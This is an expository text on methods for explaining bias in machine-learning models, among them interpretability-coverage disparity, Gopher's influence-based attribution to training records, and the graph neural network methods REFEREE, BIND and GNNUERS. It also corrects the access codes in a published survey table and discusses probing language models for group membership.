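An intrinsic explanation requires no separate method, because the model is short enough to read. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce an example trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. The model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, using the first rule that applies:

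1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict yes.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
4. Anyone else: use the prediction of a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees.

The first three rules all mention age, which the study treats as a protected attribute. A reader can see this without probing the model, and can also work out how age affects the predictions. For example, a 30-year-old with no prior crimes gets a favourable prediction from the first rule, while a 29-year-old with the same record matches none of the readable rules, so the random forest makes the prediction.

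Proxies for race take more work to assess. The readable rules don't mention race, but they count prior crimes, and such records may partly reflect policing. An auditor can see from the rules which attributes to investigate, but needs data to check whether those attributes differ between racial groups, and outside knowledge to judge whether the model should use them.

Popoola and Sheppard argue for building readable models from the start, on the grounds that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons the same way about every group. They warn of fairwashing, where someone builds a fair-looking substitute model to satisfy an auditor. An auditor who reads the actual rules avoids this problem. But they also argue that fair reasoning can't be established from observed data without causal assumptions, and reading the rules doesn't supply those either.

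A readable model can also be a poor guide to the next model the same procedure would produce. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about audits that use SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among features. Suppose two features are closely correlated and about equally important, but only one is a proxy for a protected attribute. An audit of a single trained model will then flag the proxy about half the time, and audits of two models trained with different random seeds will disagree with probability one half. The paper proposes training many models and combining the results.

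Readable models probably face a version of this problem. If postcode and bank branch carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a rule about postcodes and the next a rule about branches. Each rule would describe its own model accurately, but an auditor who approved one could find the other in its place after retraining. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) similarly warns that models that add up a separate contribution from each feature may be harder to interpret than their simple form suggests.

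### Who gets the readable decisions

The COMPAS example is a hybrid interpretable model, because its rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. The share of cases that the rules decide is the model's transparency. Jabbar Zare and colleagues studied whether different groups get equal shares of the readable part. They define a group's interpretability coverage, $IC_p$, as the proportion of its members whose cases the rules decide, and the interpretability coverage disparity as the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered groups:

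$$\text{ICD} = \max_p IC_p - \min_p IC_p$$

If the invented lender used a readable rule for 8 of its 10 comparison applicants and 5 of its 10 protected applicants, its transparency would be 0.65 and the disparity 0.3. Neither figure depends on what the lender decided about each person, so the measure concerns the fairness of explanations. It also matters for explaining unfair decisions, because the readable rules would not cover half of the protected applicants, and a bias against them could go unnoticed.

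The researchers trained models with four methods on three datasets: COMPAS, with 7,214 people; Adult, with 48,842; and a census survey on employment, with 208,358. They used ten settings per method to vary the transparency. For each setting, they trained one reference model and 1,000 others on random resamples of the training data, or 10,010 models per method. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest into four bands of transparency, and kept those with nearly the same accuracy as the reference model in their band. Then they measured coverage by age, gender and race on separate test data.

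In several cases the disparity was close to 1, meaning that the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in another. On COMPAS, one of the methods generally had lower coverage for African-American defendants than for other racial groups.

Disparities tended to rise and then fall as transparency increased, and were largest when it was between 25% and 75%. Depending on the method, this pattern was statistically significant in six to eight of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Some of it is arithmetic. At 10% transparency, the rules decide 10% of all cases, so if two groups are equally large, the rules can cover at most 20% of either group and the disparity can't exceed 0.2. At 50% transparency, it can reach 1.

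Individual people's access to a readable decision also depended on which of many similarly accurate models a developer happened to pick. If $f$ is the share of those models whose rules cover a given person, the study defines arbitrariness as

$$1 - 2\left|f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Someone covered by half the models scores 1, and someone covered by 90% scores 0.2. Arbitrariness was also highest in the middle bands.

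Jabbar Zare and colleagues then modified two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity above 0.05 on the training data. This greatly reduced disparities on the test data with little loss of accuracy, but hardly changed the arbitrariness. Decisions also often became fairer. In one test on COMPAS, for gender and the most transparent models, tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average equal-opportunity gap from about 0.25 to 0.18 and the parity gap from about 0.22 to 0.16. This approach combines an intrinsic explanation with an in-processing remedy.

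### How Gopher assigns responsibility

Gopher begins with a trained model and a measure of its bias, such as the parity gap on test data, and looks for the training records behind it. Let $F(\theta)$ be the bias of the original model and $F(\theta_{-S})$ the bias of a model trained in the same way without a subset $S$ of the records. Pradhan and colleagues define the causal responsibility of $S$ as the proportion of the bias that its removal eliminates:

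$$R(S) = \frac{F(\theta) - F(\theta_{-S})}{F(\theta)}$$

If removing a subset cuts the bias from 0.20 to 0.12, its responsibility is 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. If the bias rises to 0.25 instead, the responsibility is −0.25. If the removal reversed the gap, leaving a bias of −0.05, the responsibility would be 1.25, but the subset wouldn't count as a root cause because the definition requires the remaining bias to be zero or more.

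Large subsets have an advantage on this measure. Removing all the data, for instance, would leave a model that guesses at random and treats everyone alike. Gopher therefore ranks subsets by responsibility divided by their share of the training data. If the subset with a responsibility of 0.4 contains 5% of the records, its score is 8. A subset with 20% of the records whose removal cuts the bias to 0.08 has a higher responsibility, 0.6, but a score of only 3. In the Adult data, removing all married people would eliminate almost all the bias, but they make up about 47% of the records, so they don't appear among the top explanations.

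### Estimating a removal without retraining

Calculating responsibility exactly would require training a new model for every subset. Even a small neural network took more than 10 seconds to retrain on the Adult data, and the search can cover tens of thousands of subsets. Gopher estimates the effect with influence functions instead.

Training chooses the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over $n$ records. One can picture them at the bottom of a valley. Removing a record tilts the valley slightly, and the lowest point moves. How far it moves depends on the record's gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, which is its pull on the parameters, and on the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the valley curves. The first-order estimate for a subset adds up the effects of its records:

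$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in S} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The gradient of the bias measure converts this shift into an estimated change in bias:

$$\Delta F \approx \nabla F(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\Delta\theta$$

Adding the effects assumes that removing one record doesn't change the effect of removing another. This is false even for a model that just averages ten numbers. Suppose the average is 10 and someone removes two records that each have the value 20. The first-order estimate is that each removal lowers the average by (20 − 10)/10 = 1, for a total of 2. But the remaining eight numbers add up to 60 and average 7.5, so the average actually falls by 2.5.

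The second-order estimate divides by the number of records that remain and adds a correction for any difference in curvature between the subset and the whole dataset. For an average, every record has the same curvature, so the correction is zero and the estimate is 20/8 = 2.5, which is exactly right.

The derivation of influence functions assumes a smooth loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. On a dataset of German bank customers, second-order estimates came close to the results of retraining, especially when removing records changed the parameters only slightly. With a neural network on the Adult data, they greatly underestimated the effects. Gopher needs gradients and Hessians, so its classification as black-box in one of its two rows is hard to defend. Random forests don't provide these derivatives, so *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests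 using Machine Unlearning* (2024) replaces influence functions with techniques for removing the effect of particular records from a trained model.

### Searching for patterns

Gopher searches only subsets that a short pattern can describe, such as women aged 45 or over. It starts with single conditions and drops any that cover less than a set share of the data (5% in the main experiments). It then merges pairs of patterns that differ in one condition. Adding a condition can only shrink a subset, so once a pattern is too rare, Gopher can skip any longer pattern that contains it.

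Another, riskier shortcut keeps explanations short but misses some of the best ones. Gopher discards a merged pattern unless its estimated responsibility exceeds that of both patterns it came from. The merged pattern covers fewer records, so removing less data has to reduce the bias more, which can happen only if the records left in place help to counteract the bias. Suppose removing everyone aged 45 or over would cut the bias by 40%, and removing only the women among them would cut it by 38%. Gopher would discard the pattern for women aged 45 or over, even though it is the more precise explanation.

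On the German data, the search produced 2,770 candidates with three conditions in 1.6 seconds, and 62,955 with six conditions in about 25 minutes. Gopher then works down the ranking and skips any pattern that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen. Preparing the calculation can take longer than the search. For the neural network on the Adult data, preparation took about 1,800 seconds and finding the top three explanations took 56 seconds. One could retrain the network fewer than 190 times in the same time, so the preparation saves time only when there are many subsets to check.

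### What the experiments found

Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher on the Adult dataset, the German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, and a dataset of 72,548 police stops in New York. For the police stops, the model predicted whether officers frisked the person stopped. The researchers checked the top explanations by retraining the model without the records those explanations covered.

Gopher can also update records instead of removing them. For each subset, it looks for the one change, applied to every record, that would reduce the bias the most. It adjusts the values step by step in the direction that lowers the estimated bias, keeping them within the range the data allow. These are the results for the top three explanations on each dataset, using logistic regression.

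| Dataset and protected attribute | Share of training data | Bias reduction from removal | Bias reduction from update |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, age | 5.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German, age | 6.25% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| German, age | 5.13% | 14.8% | 5.4% |
| Adult, gender | 9.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult, gender | 14.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| Adult, gender | 7.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Police stops, race | 16.9% | 25.6% | 14.3% |
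| Police stops, race | 13.0% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Police stops, race | 7.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |

The German model favours older people, and removing the records of women aged 45 or over, at most 50 customers, eliminated more than half of the bias. The records behind the two leading German explanations mostly describe older people labelled "low risk". Pradhan and colleagues suggest that these records may contain errors and deserve attention, but a high responsibility doesn't show that a record is wrong. The invented lender could also shrink its gap by deleting accurate records of comparison-group borrowers who repaid their loans. Gopher shows which records produce the bias, but someone who knows the data must decide whether they are mistaken, unrepresentative or true.

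One pattern Gopher found in the Adult data describes husbands who work less than 40 hours a week for the federal government. The pattern makes little sense unless the reader knows that the records give household income for married people, which makes marriage look like a reason for high earnings.

Updates reduced the bias more than removal did in three of the nine cases, and in one case they had almost no effect. Some updates would make no sense as corrections to the data. For example, the update for the older women in the German data turns them into younger men. It does suggest, though, that age and gender are the features through which this subset affects the model.

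Gopher reduced bias less with the neural network on Adult, where its top three explanations reduced it by 12%, 11% and 6%. It also didn't always beat a simpler baseline, a decision tree built from first-order estimates. On the police stops, the tree's best subset contained 13.2% of the data and reduced the bias by 27%, while Gopher's contained 16.9% and reduced it by 25.6%. The tree's other two subsets did worse.

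In another test, the researchers planted harmful records in the training data. A standard outlier detector found none of them because they resembled the genuine records. When the researchers grouped the data into clusters and ranked the clusters by second-order influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records.

### Is Gopher post-hoc?

The code is correct when judged by timing. Gopher needs a trained model before it can run, and its answers depend on that model. On the Adult data, its leading pattern for the neural network differed from the one for logistic regression. ExDis would give the same answer for a dataset whatever model someone later trained on it.

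The code still groups Gopher with methods that work differently. A counterfactual explanation holds the model fixed and changes a person's features, while Gopher keeps the test cases fixed and estimates the result of a different training run. The training records it identifies existed before the model, so pre-processing is a natural remedy. Someone who knows only that a method is post-hoc can't tell whether to give its results to the people who run the model or to those who collect the data. The column would be more useful if it recorded what an explanation identifies and where a remedy could act.

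| Method | When the explanation arises | What it identifies | Where a remedy could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | Before training, or after it if the labels are a model's decisions | A subgroup | Training data |
| ExDis | Before training | A subpopulation and a factor with unequal effects | Policy outside the model, or training data |
| Counterfactual situation testing | Once someone has recorded decisions | One person's possible discrimination | The individual decision |
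| Hybrid interpretable model | During training | The rules and the cases they decide | Training of the model |
| Gopher | After training | Training records | Training data |

Methods for explaining unfairness before and during training already existed when Fragkathoulas and colleagues compiled their table. Situation testing, which Alvarez extends, dates from 2011, and researchers were building hybrid models with readable rules by 2020. The column is therefore uniform because of which publications the table includes, and it shouldn't discourage anyone from looking for an explanation before training a model.

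## Model access and the types of model a method fits

Gopher requires the training data and the ability to compute the model's derivatives. A bank's developers have both, but a refused applicant doesn't and an outside auditor usually doesn't either. The access column of the 2024 table is meant to show which methods readers can use with the access they have, and the agnostic column is meant to show whether a method works on their model. Both columns are less reliable than they look. At least five of the 21 entries have the wrong access code, and all five errors make a method seem easier for outsiders to use than it is.

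### What each level of access allows

With black-box access, a person submits records and reads the results. Suppose the invented lender puts its rule behind a web form that answers only yes or no. The applicant who earns 40 and owes 22 knows that the income shortfall is a whole number no greater than 16. Raising the income by 8, 4 or 2 gets a yes, but raising it by 1 gets a no, so the applicant learns in four queries that the shortfall is 2. An auditor with many people's records could do the same for each of them, and could also calculate the parity gap if the records include group membership. Calculating the equal-opportunity gap would also require knowing who truly deserved a loan.

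A form that returns a number reveals more than one that returns only yes or no. The applicant's record gives a margin of 18. Raising income by 1 gives 19 and raising debt by 1 gives 17, so one extra query per feature shows how strongly that feature affects the result. Gradient access provides these rates of change, or slopes, without the extra queries. In a neural network, backpropagation finds the slope for every input in a single backward pass through the calculations, which saves little time with two features but a lot with a million.

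Gradients can also be calculated for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. These gradients show how the margin would change if, for example, the model gave debt slightly more weight. Someone who can only submit records can't measure this directly, because queries don't change the parameters. Influence functions need these gradients to estimate how the parameters would shift if some training records were missing.

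Full access means being able to inspect everything inside the model. For the invented lender, that means reading the rule and seeing that it doesn't mention group membership. A neural network has no such rule, but its owner can examine its parameters and the intermediate values it computes for each person.

| Who | Usual access to the model | Usual data | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
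| Refused applicant | One decision, and sometimes a form for trying other values | Their own record | Their own shortfall, if there is a form |
| Outside auditor | Black-box, unless the developer or a regulator arranges more | Records they collect or receive, often without group membership | Gaps between groups, and the changes that would reverse refusals |
| Developer | Full | Training data and past decisions | All of this, plus the influence of training records and the model's internal workings |

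Full access to a model doesn't guarantee access to data. Anyone can download the parameters of some large models without seeing the training data. They could then compute gradients but couldn't use Gopher, which needs that data. An auditor with thousands of records but only black-box access can compare groups in ways that someone with the whole model and no records can't. The 2024 table has no column for data.

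### Why the two columns coincide

The access and agnostic columns always match, so one of them is redundant. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because gradient methods always exclude some types of model, such as decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another.

Black-box access doesn't make a method model-agnostic, as the two query-only methods for linear models show. For example, a simple method could query the invented lender a few times, find that each extra unit of income adds 1 to the margin, and calculate that the applicant with a margin of 18 needs an income of 42. If the lender instead counted only half of any income above 41, the same queries near the applicant's current income of 40 would give the same answer, but an income of 42 would produce a margin of only 19.5. The applicant would need 43, so the method would no longer fit the model even though its access hadn't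 changed.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues state that a black-box method is not model-agnostic if it requires specific input features or domain knowledge. Their table doesn't follow this rule. It codes LEWIS, causal path decomposition and fair causal recourse as model-agnostic, although all three require knowledge of what causes what, which is domain knowledge. The table's coding is more useful than the rule here, because needing a causal graph doesn't restrict the type of model a method fits.

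The table may contain one real case of a black-box method that is model-specific. The knowledge-graph re-ranking method only reorders a recommender's output, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. But it works only with recommenders that justify their suggestions with paths through a knowledge graph, and most don't.

The two correctly coded gradient entries also differ greatly in the range of models they fit. Pradhan and colleagues designed Gopher for any model trained by minimising a twice-differentiable loss, including logistic regression, support vector machines (which separate classes with the widest possible margin) and ordinary neural networks. The GNN training-node method needs the same kind of access but fits only graph neural networks. "Model-specific" is accurate for both, but a reader with a logistic regression can use only Gopher. Naming the family of models in each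 row would be more helpful than giving one of two letters.

Gopher's demonstration paper is coded as black-box and model-agnostic, and both codes are wrong. The system estimates the effect of removing certain records using either influence functions or a single step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters to reduce error. Both use gradients. Retraining the model without each candidate subset would measure the same effect without gradients, and would also work for decision trees. However, it would be slow, and it would require the training data and control over training, which is still far more access than submitting queries.

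### How links can carry bias

Three more entries concern graph neural networks. These models make predictions about items, called nodes, from the nodes' features and the links between them. The first layer combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The second layer combines each node's result with its neighbours' results, so information has travelled along two links. A two-layer network's prediction for a node therefore depends only on nodes at most two links away. These nodes and their links form the node's computation graph.

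A bank might represent its clients as nodes in a graph and link those who do business with each other. Two applicants with identical finances could then get different decisions because they are linked to different clients. If people mostly deal with members of their own group, past disadvantage can spread along the links even when the model doesn't use group membership. An explanation of such a decision has to identify which links were responsible.

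### REFEREE finds two sets of links

The table lists REFEREE, a method from *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), as "GNN edge sets". For a given node, it selects the links that contribute most to bias and, separately, the links that do most to reduce it. Dong, Wang and colleagues developed it with bank managers in mind, who could use it to scrutinise a particular loan decision.

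This requires a measure of bias for a single prediction, although the parity gap describes only groups. REFEREE starts from the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one would have to move one group's predictions to match the other's. Suppose two protected applicants have approval probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and two comparison applicants have 0.5 and 0.7. Pairing the lower values and the higher values gives differences of 0.3 and 0.3, so the distance $D$ is 0.3. The bias of node $i$ is the largest reduction that changing its prediction alone could achieve:

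$$B_i = D - D_{\min}(i)$$

Raising the first applicant's prediction from 0.2 to 0.7 would leave differences of 0.1 and 0, for a distance of 0.05. No other value gives a smaller distance, so this applicant's bias is 0.25. The comparison applicant at 0.7 also has a bias of 0.25, because lowering that prediction to 0.2 would reduce the distance just as much. A high score means that a prediction contributes to the gap between the groups, whether or not the person has suffered from it.

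REFEREE then trains two explainers, while the graph neural network's parameters stay fixed. Each explainer assigns an importance to every link in the node's computation graph, keeps the most important ones and lets the network repeat its prediction with only those links. The bias explainer looks for links that make the distance between the groups as large as possible, and the fairness explainer for links that make it as small as possible. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

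$$\text{gap} + \alpha\,(\text{similarity}) + \beta\,(\text{infidelity}) + \gamma\,(\text{size})$$

- The gap term is the distance that results from the fairness explainer's links minus the distance that results from the bias explainer's.
- The similarity term penalises the explainers for choosing the same links. One node's prediction barely affects the overall distance, so without this term both explainers tend to settle on similar answers.
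- The infidelity term penalises selections that change the network's decision about the node.
- The size term penalises selections that contain too many links.

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of the last three terms. Two explainers are necessary because a link that adds no bias may be irrelevant. The fairness explainer has to find links that actively reduce the gap in the predictions.

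Dong and colleagues tested REFEREE on datasets of German bank clients, American defendants and credit card users, explaining 50 randomly chosen nodes in each. On the German data, the bias explainer's links raised the node's bias by 14.3 or 15.7 units, depending on which existing explanation method REFEREE built on, compared with 8.7 for the best alternative. The fairness explainer's links lowered the bias by 14.5 or 12.0 units, compared with 9.4 for the best alternative. REFEREE also did best on the other two datasets. A unit is one ten-thousandth of a normalised distance, so the effects are tiny in absolute terms, as expected when only one prediction among thousands changes.

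The researchers also checked whether the network made the same decision with only the selected links. It did for 84% to 92% of nodes, across three types of graph neural network and three datasets. For the other nodes, the selected links led to a different decision from the one they were meant to explain. A standard explanation method that ignores bias did about as well, with the same range.

A bank manager might also struggle with the length of the explanations. In the main test, the researchers allowed up to 500 links in each explanation. A list of several hundred links doesn't tell anyone much about why one client was refused, unless someone also works out what the links have in common.

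REFEREE's published codes are black-box and model-agnostic, but they should be gradient and model-specific, because it trains its explainers by gradient descent and the gradients have to pass through the graph neural network. One could look for the same explanation using only queries, by deleting links and observing the new prediction, but a node with just 20 links in its computation graph has more than a million possible sets of links to delete. REFEREE worked with all three types of graph neural network in the tests, so it is specific to a family of models and not to one design.

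### BIND traces bias to training nodes

REFEREE explains one prediction by its links, while BIND (listed in the table as GNN training nodes) explains a whole model's bias by the nodes it was trained on. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced BIND in *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution*, where they asked how much the bias would change if one training node had never existed.

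The parity gap is too coarse for this question. In the example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, suppose the model approves anyone at 0.5 or above. If removing a training node raised the first probability from 0.2 to 0.25, no decision would change and the parity gap would stay at 1, but the Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.3 to 0.275. BIND therefore measures bias, $\Gamma$, as the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predicted probabilities, either for everyone (corresponding to the parity gap) or only for people who truly merit a favourable outcome (corresponding to the equal-opportunity gap).

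Like Gopher, BIND uses influence functions to avoid retraining, but it has to deal with a complication. Gopher's records are separate people, so removing one removes a single term from the training loss. In a graph, a node also sends information to its neighbours, and removing it changes their losses too. BIND adds up these changes. If $L_j$ is the loss for a neighbour $j$, $G_j$ is the neighbour's computation graph and $G_{j,-i}$ is the same graph without node $i$, the additional term is

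$$\tilde{L}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( L_j(G_j) - L_j(G_{j,-i}) \right)$$

where the sum covers the other training nodes in the computation graph of $i$. The estimated change in bias from deleting node $i$ from a graph with $m$ training nodes is then

$$\Delta\Gamma \approx \frac{1}{m}\, \nabla\Gamma^{\top} H^{-1} \left( \nabla L_i + \nabla \tilde{L}_i \right)$$

where $H$ is again the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves. A negative value means that deleting the node would reduce the bias. The published derivation has a minus sign in front of this estimate, but the definitions that precede it imply a plus, so anyone who implements the method should check the direction on a few nodes by retraining.

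The estimate leaves out one effect of deleting a training node. The node can no longer send information to the people the model makes predictions about, which changes those predictions even if the model's parameters stay the same. Dong and colleagues justify the omission by proving that this effect shrinks quickly with distance. If a single path connects two nodes and the nodes along it average ten links each, the relative change in the second node's internal representation is at most 1/10 when the nodes are direct neighbours and 1/100 when they are two links apart. A change of 1/10 may not be negligible, so the estimate is probably least reliable when a training node has many direct neighbours among these people.

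The tests used four datasets. Income links people in the Adult data, and Recidivism links defendants with similar records. Pokec-z and Pokec-n come from a Slovak social network, where the protected attribute is a user's region and the model predicts their field of work. Estimating a node's influence was more than 450 times as fast as retraining the model without that node. The correlation between the estimates and the actual changes was over 0.9 on all four datasets, and it was lower when the estimates ignored the neighbours' losses. However, the researchers calculated these correlations for sets of nodes chosen for their especially large combined estimated influence. Most single nodes have estimates close to zero, and the correlations don't show how accurate those estimates are.

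The researchers then deleted the most harmful 1% or 10% of training nodes and trained new models. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Deleted | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 25.9 | 32.3 | 74.7% |
| Income | 1% | 19.2 | 26.4 | 75.2% |
| Income | 10% | 14.7 | 16.2 | 71.7% |
| Recidivism | None | 7.5 | 5.2 | 89.8% |
| Recidivism | 1% | 7.4 | 5.1 | 88.7% |
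| Recidivism | 10% | 6.6 | 4.2 | 88.5% |
| Pokec-z | None | 7.3 | 7.6 | 63.2% |
| Pokec-z | 1% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 63.5% |
| Pokec-z | 10% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 62.9% |
| Pokec-n | None | 6.6 | 2.3 | 58.5% |
| Pokec-n | 1% | 5.9 | 1.2 | 60.6% |
| Pokec-n | 10% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 58.8% |

On Income, deleting 1% of the nodes removed about a quarter of the parity gap without reducing accuracy, which suggests that BIND had found nodes that contribute to the bias. The bias on Recidivism hardly changed, so its sources are either spread over many nodes or lie elsewhere. On Pokec-n, deleting 1% of the nodes halved the equal-opportunity gap, but deleting 10% returned it almost to its original size. BIND chose nodes to reduce an equally weighted mix of the two bias measures, so one gap could fall while the other rose.

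BIND's published codes, gradient and model-specific, are correct, but BIND also needs the training graph, which the codes don't cover. Its output is harder to interpret than Gopher's because it gives each node a number without describing what the influential nodes have in common.

### GNNUERS deletes links from a recommender

Recommenders can also use graph neural networks. The nodes are users and items, and a link records that a user watched, bought or listened to something. In *GNNUERS*, Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) looked for the links that lead such a system to serve one group of users better than another. They point out that influence methods like BIND would attribute the unfairness to certain users' presence in the data, whereas links show what users did. Their explanations are meant for system designers and companies, arguing that an explanation of a whole system gives an individual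 user little information.

GNNUERS measures how useful a user's recommendations are with NDCG, a score that is higher when relevant items appear near the top of a list. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' average scores. The method works as follows:

1. Train the recommender and freeze its parameters.
2. Give every link in the training data an adjustable number that determines whether the link stays or goes. All links stay at first.
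3. Let the frozen recommender produce new scores from the remaining links.
4. Calculate a loss that combines the squared difference in usefulness between the groups with a penalty for deleting links.
5. Use backpropagation to find how each link's number affects the loss, adjust the numbers and repeat from step 3. A link that has gone can't return.

NDCG depends on the order of a list, which changes in jumps, so the loss uses a smooth approximation that has gradients. The penalty for deletions is proportional to

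$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

where $c$ is the total amount of change to the graph. This fraction reaches 0.99 when $c$ is 99 and 0.9999 when $c$ is 9,999. The penalty therefore discourages the first few dozen deletions but hardly distinguishes a hundred from ten thousand, which makes it a weak guarantee that the explanation is minimal.

Deleting a link can help one group and harm the other, so the two aims can conflict. In GNNUERS, Medda and colleagues resolve this by updating the links only from the viewpoint of the group with better recommendations. The method therefore closes the gap mainly by making that group's recommendations worse. This is acceptable for an explanation, which aims to find the links that gave the group its advantage, but it would make little sense as a way to repair a recommender.

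The researchers tested three recommenders on datasets about films, groceries, music and insurance. For films and groceries, GNNUERS significantly narrowed the gap between younger and older users, in some cases by deleting only 1% of the links. It also narrowed the gap between men and women for films and music with all three recommenders. On the small insurance dataset, with 346 users and 20 products, it didn't consistently reduce the age gap.

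The effect on usefulness varied widely. The table shows changes in NDCG for age groups, with the better-served group first. The restricted version may delete only the better-served group's links.

| Data and recommender | Version | Better-served group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, NGCF | Standard | Younger −11.6% | Older −2.7% |
| Films, NGCF | Restricted | Younger −9.2% | Older −0.4% |
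| Films, GCMC | Standard | Younger −21.6% | Older −11.6% |
| Groceries, NGCF | Restricted | Older −13.2% | Younger −1.9% |
| Groceries, GCMC | Standard | Older −78.9% | Younger −67.0% |

The results for films with NGCF fit the method's purpose. Older users lost little, so the deleted links were mostly ones that had favoured younger users. In the last row, however, both groups lost most of the value of their recommendations. Medda and colleagues warn that a system with no relevant recommendations for anyone would show no disparity, and under their definition, an ideal explanation must keep usefulness about the same. Their conclusion that the worse-served group suffers only a negligible loss doesn't hold for this case.

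The deleted links also need interpretation because one percent of the training links in the film data is about 7,000 links. Medda and colleagues examined which users the links belonged to. In the grocery data, GNNUERS deleted more links from the most active older users and from those whose purchases overlapped most with other older users'. In the film data, most deleted links belonged to younger users, with no clear pattern within that group.

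GNNUERS is coded as black-box and agnostic, but the correct codes are gradient and model-specific, because step 5 sends gradients through the recommender. Estimating those gradients from queries would take one query per link, or about 700,000 for a single adjustment in the film data, and each query would require running the whole recommender on an altered history. An outsider couldn't submit such queries anyway, because a public interface doesn't let anyone erase what other people have watched. The fairness type, "exposure", is also wrong. Exposure concerns the attention that items receive, but GNNUERS compares how well the system serves groups of users.

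The same experiments included CASPER, a model-agnostic method that looks for the one link whose removal would change recommendations the most. Removing that link rarely reduced unfairness by much. CASPER was the only published alternative in the comparison, but it is not a fair test of what black-box methods can achieve, because it looks for instability rather than unfairness and deletes only one link.

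### Two senses of "black box"

CEF and CFairER, which also explain unfairness in recommenders, have the same two codes. CEF's access code probably comes from the ambiguity of "black box." *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), which introduced CEF, repeatedly uses the term to mean that people can't easily understand the recommender, but in the access column it means that a method can only submit queries. CEF is instead a gradient method. It searches for a small change to a feature that would make exposure fairer, and since counts of recommended items change in jumps, it replaces them with the recommender's smoothly varying scores to get usable gradients. It works with a fairly wide range of recommenders, since they only need to have such gradients and take descriptions of users and items as inputs.

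CFairER learns by trial and error which attributes affect fairness, so it doesn't need the recommender's gradients. But in each trial it combines an attribute with the vectors (lists of numbers) that the recommender has learned for users and items, and then recalculates the recommendations. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Fairness in Recommendation* (2023), the recommender is a matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their two vectors together. Those vectors are the entire model, so a method that can read and alter them has full access. CFairER therefore belongs under the full-access code, the only access code that the table never uses. It is also model-specific, since it needs a recommender that represents users and items as vectors.

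### The corrected codes

These are the seven entries that need more than black-box access.

| Entry | Published codes | Corrected codes | Models it fits | Data it also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (research paper) | Gradient, specific | No change | Models with a twice-differentiable loss | Training records |
| Gopher (demonstration) | Black-box, agnostic | Gradient, specific | Models with a twice-differentiable loss | Training records |
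| BIND | Gradient, specific | No change | Graph neural networks | Training graph |
| REFEREE | Black-box, agnostic | Gradient, specific | Graph neural networks | Links around the node, everyone's predictions and groups |
| GNNUERS | Black-box, agnostic | Gradient, specific | Recommenders based on graph neural networks | All links, users' groups and the items they later chose |
| CEF | Black-box, agnostic | Gradient, specific | Differentiable recommenders with feature inputs | Features of users and items |
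| CFairER | Black-box, agnostic | Full, specific | Recommenders with a vector for each user and item | Attributes of users and items |

The table should therefore have 14 black-box entries, 6 gradient entries and 1 full-access entry, instead of the current 19, 2 and 0. Fourteen entries are model-agnostic and seven are model-specific. With Gopher counted once, the share of black-box methods falls from 18 of 20 to 14 of 20. The two columns still match after these corrections, unless the knowledge-graph re-ranking is also changed to model-specific.

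Even 14 may be too many, because Equalizing recourse trains a new classifier, which nobody can do by querying an existing one. Its black-box label applies at most to the step that measures how far people are from a favourable decision.

The corrections matter most to outsiders who want to examine models other than ordinary classifiers. Of the 14 remaining black-box entries, 11 explain classifiers, two explain recommenders, one explains rankings, and none explains a graph neural network. To examine a graph neural network with REFEREE or GNNUERS, an auditor would need at least the network's gradients and the graph itself, although the published codes suggest that the auditor could do so without the developer's help.

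### Looking for group membership inside a model

With full access to a model, researchers can test whether it infers a person's group and whether that inference affects its output. This is especially relevant to language models, which can detect clues to gender or ethnicity in a name or turn of phrase. Bowen and colleagues detected racial bias in language models by altering loan applications and comparing the answers, but such a test doesn't show how the models produce those answers.

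A language model turns a text into lists of numbers and revises them layer by layer. An auditor with full access can record these numbers for many applicants and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each applicant's group from them. If the probe succeeds, the model's internal state contains information about the group, even if no application mentions it.

The model may not use that information, however. For example, a model's internal state might be just two numbers. The first averages 3 for the comparison group and 1 for the protected group, and the second averages 1 for both. A probe could use the first number to tell the groups apart. If the model's approval score is the first number plus twice the second, the groups' average scores are 5 and 3. Setting the first number to 2 for everyone makes both averages 4, so the group information caused the difference. If the score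 depended only on the second number, the probe would work just as well, but the same change would not affect the scores. An auditor therefore has to alter the internal state, as well as read it, to find out whether the model uses the information.

The result of such a change can still be ambiguous. If the first number also reflects income, setting it to 2 removes information about both income and the group. The gap would close whether the model had penalised people for their group or for earning less, so the auditor couldn't tell which had happened.

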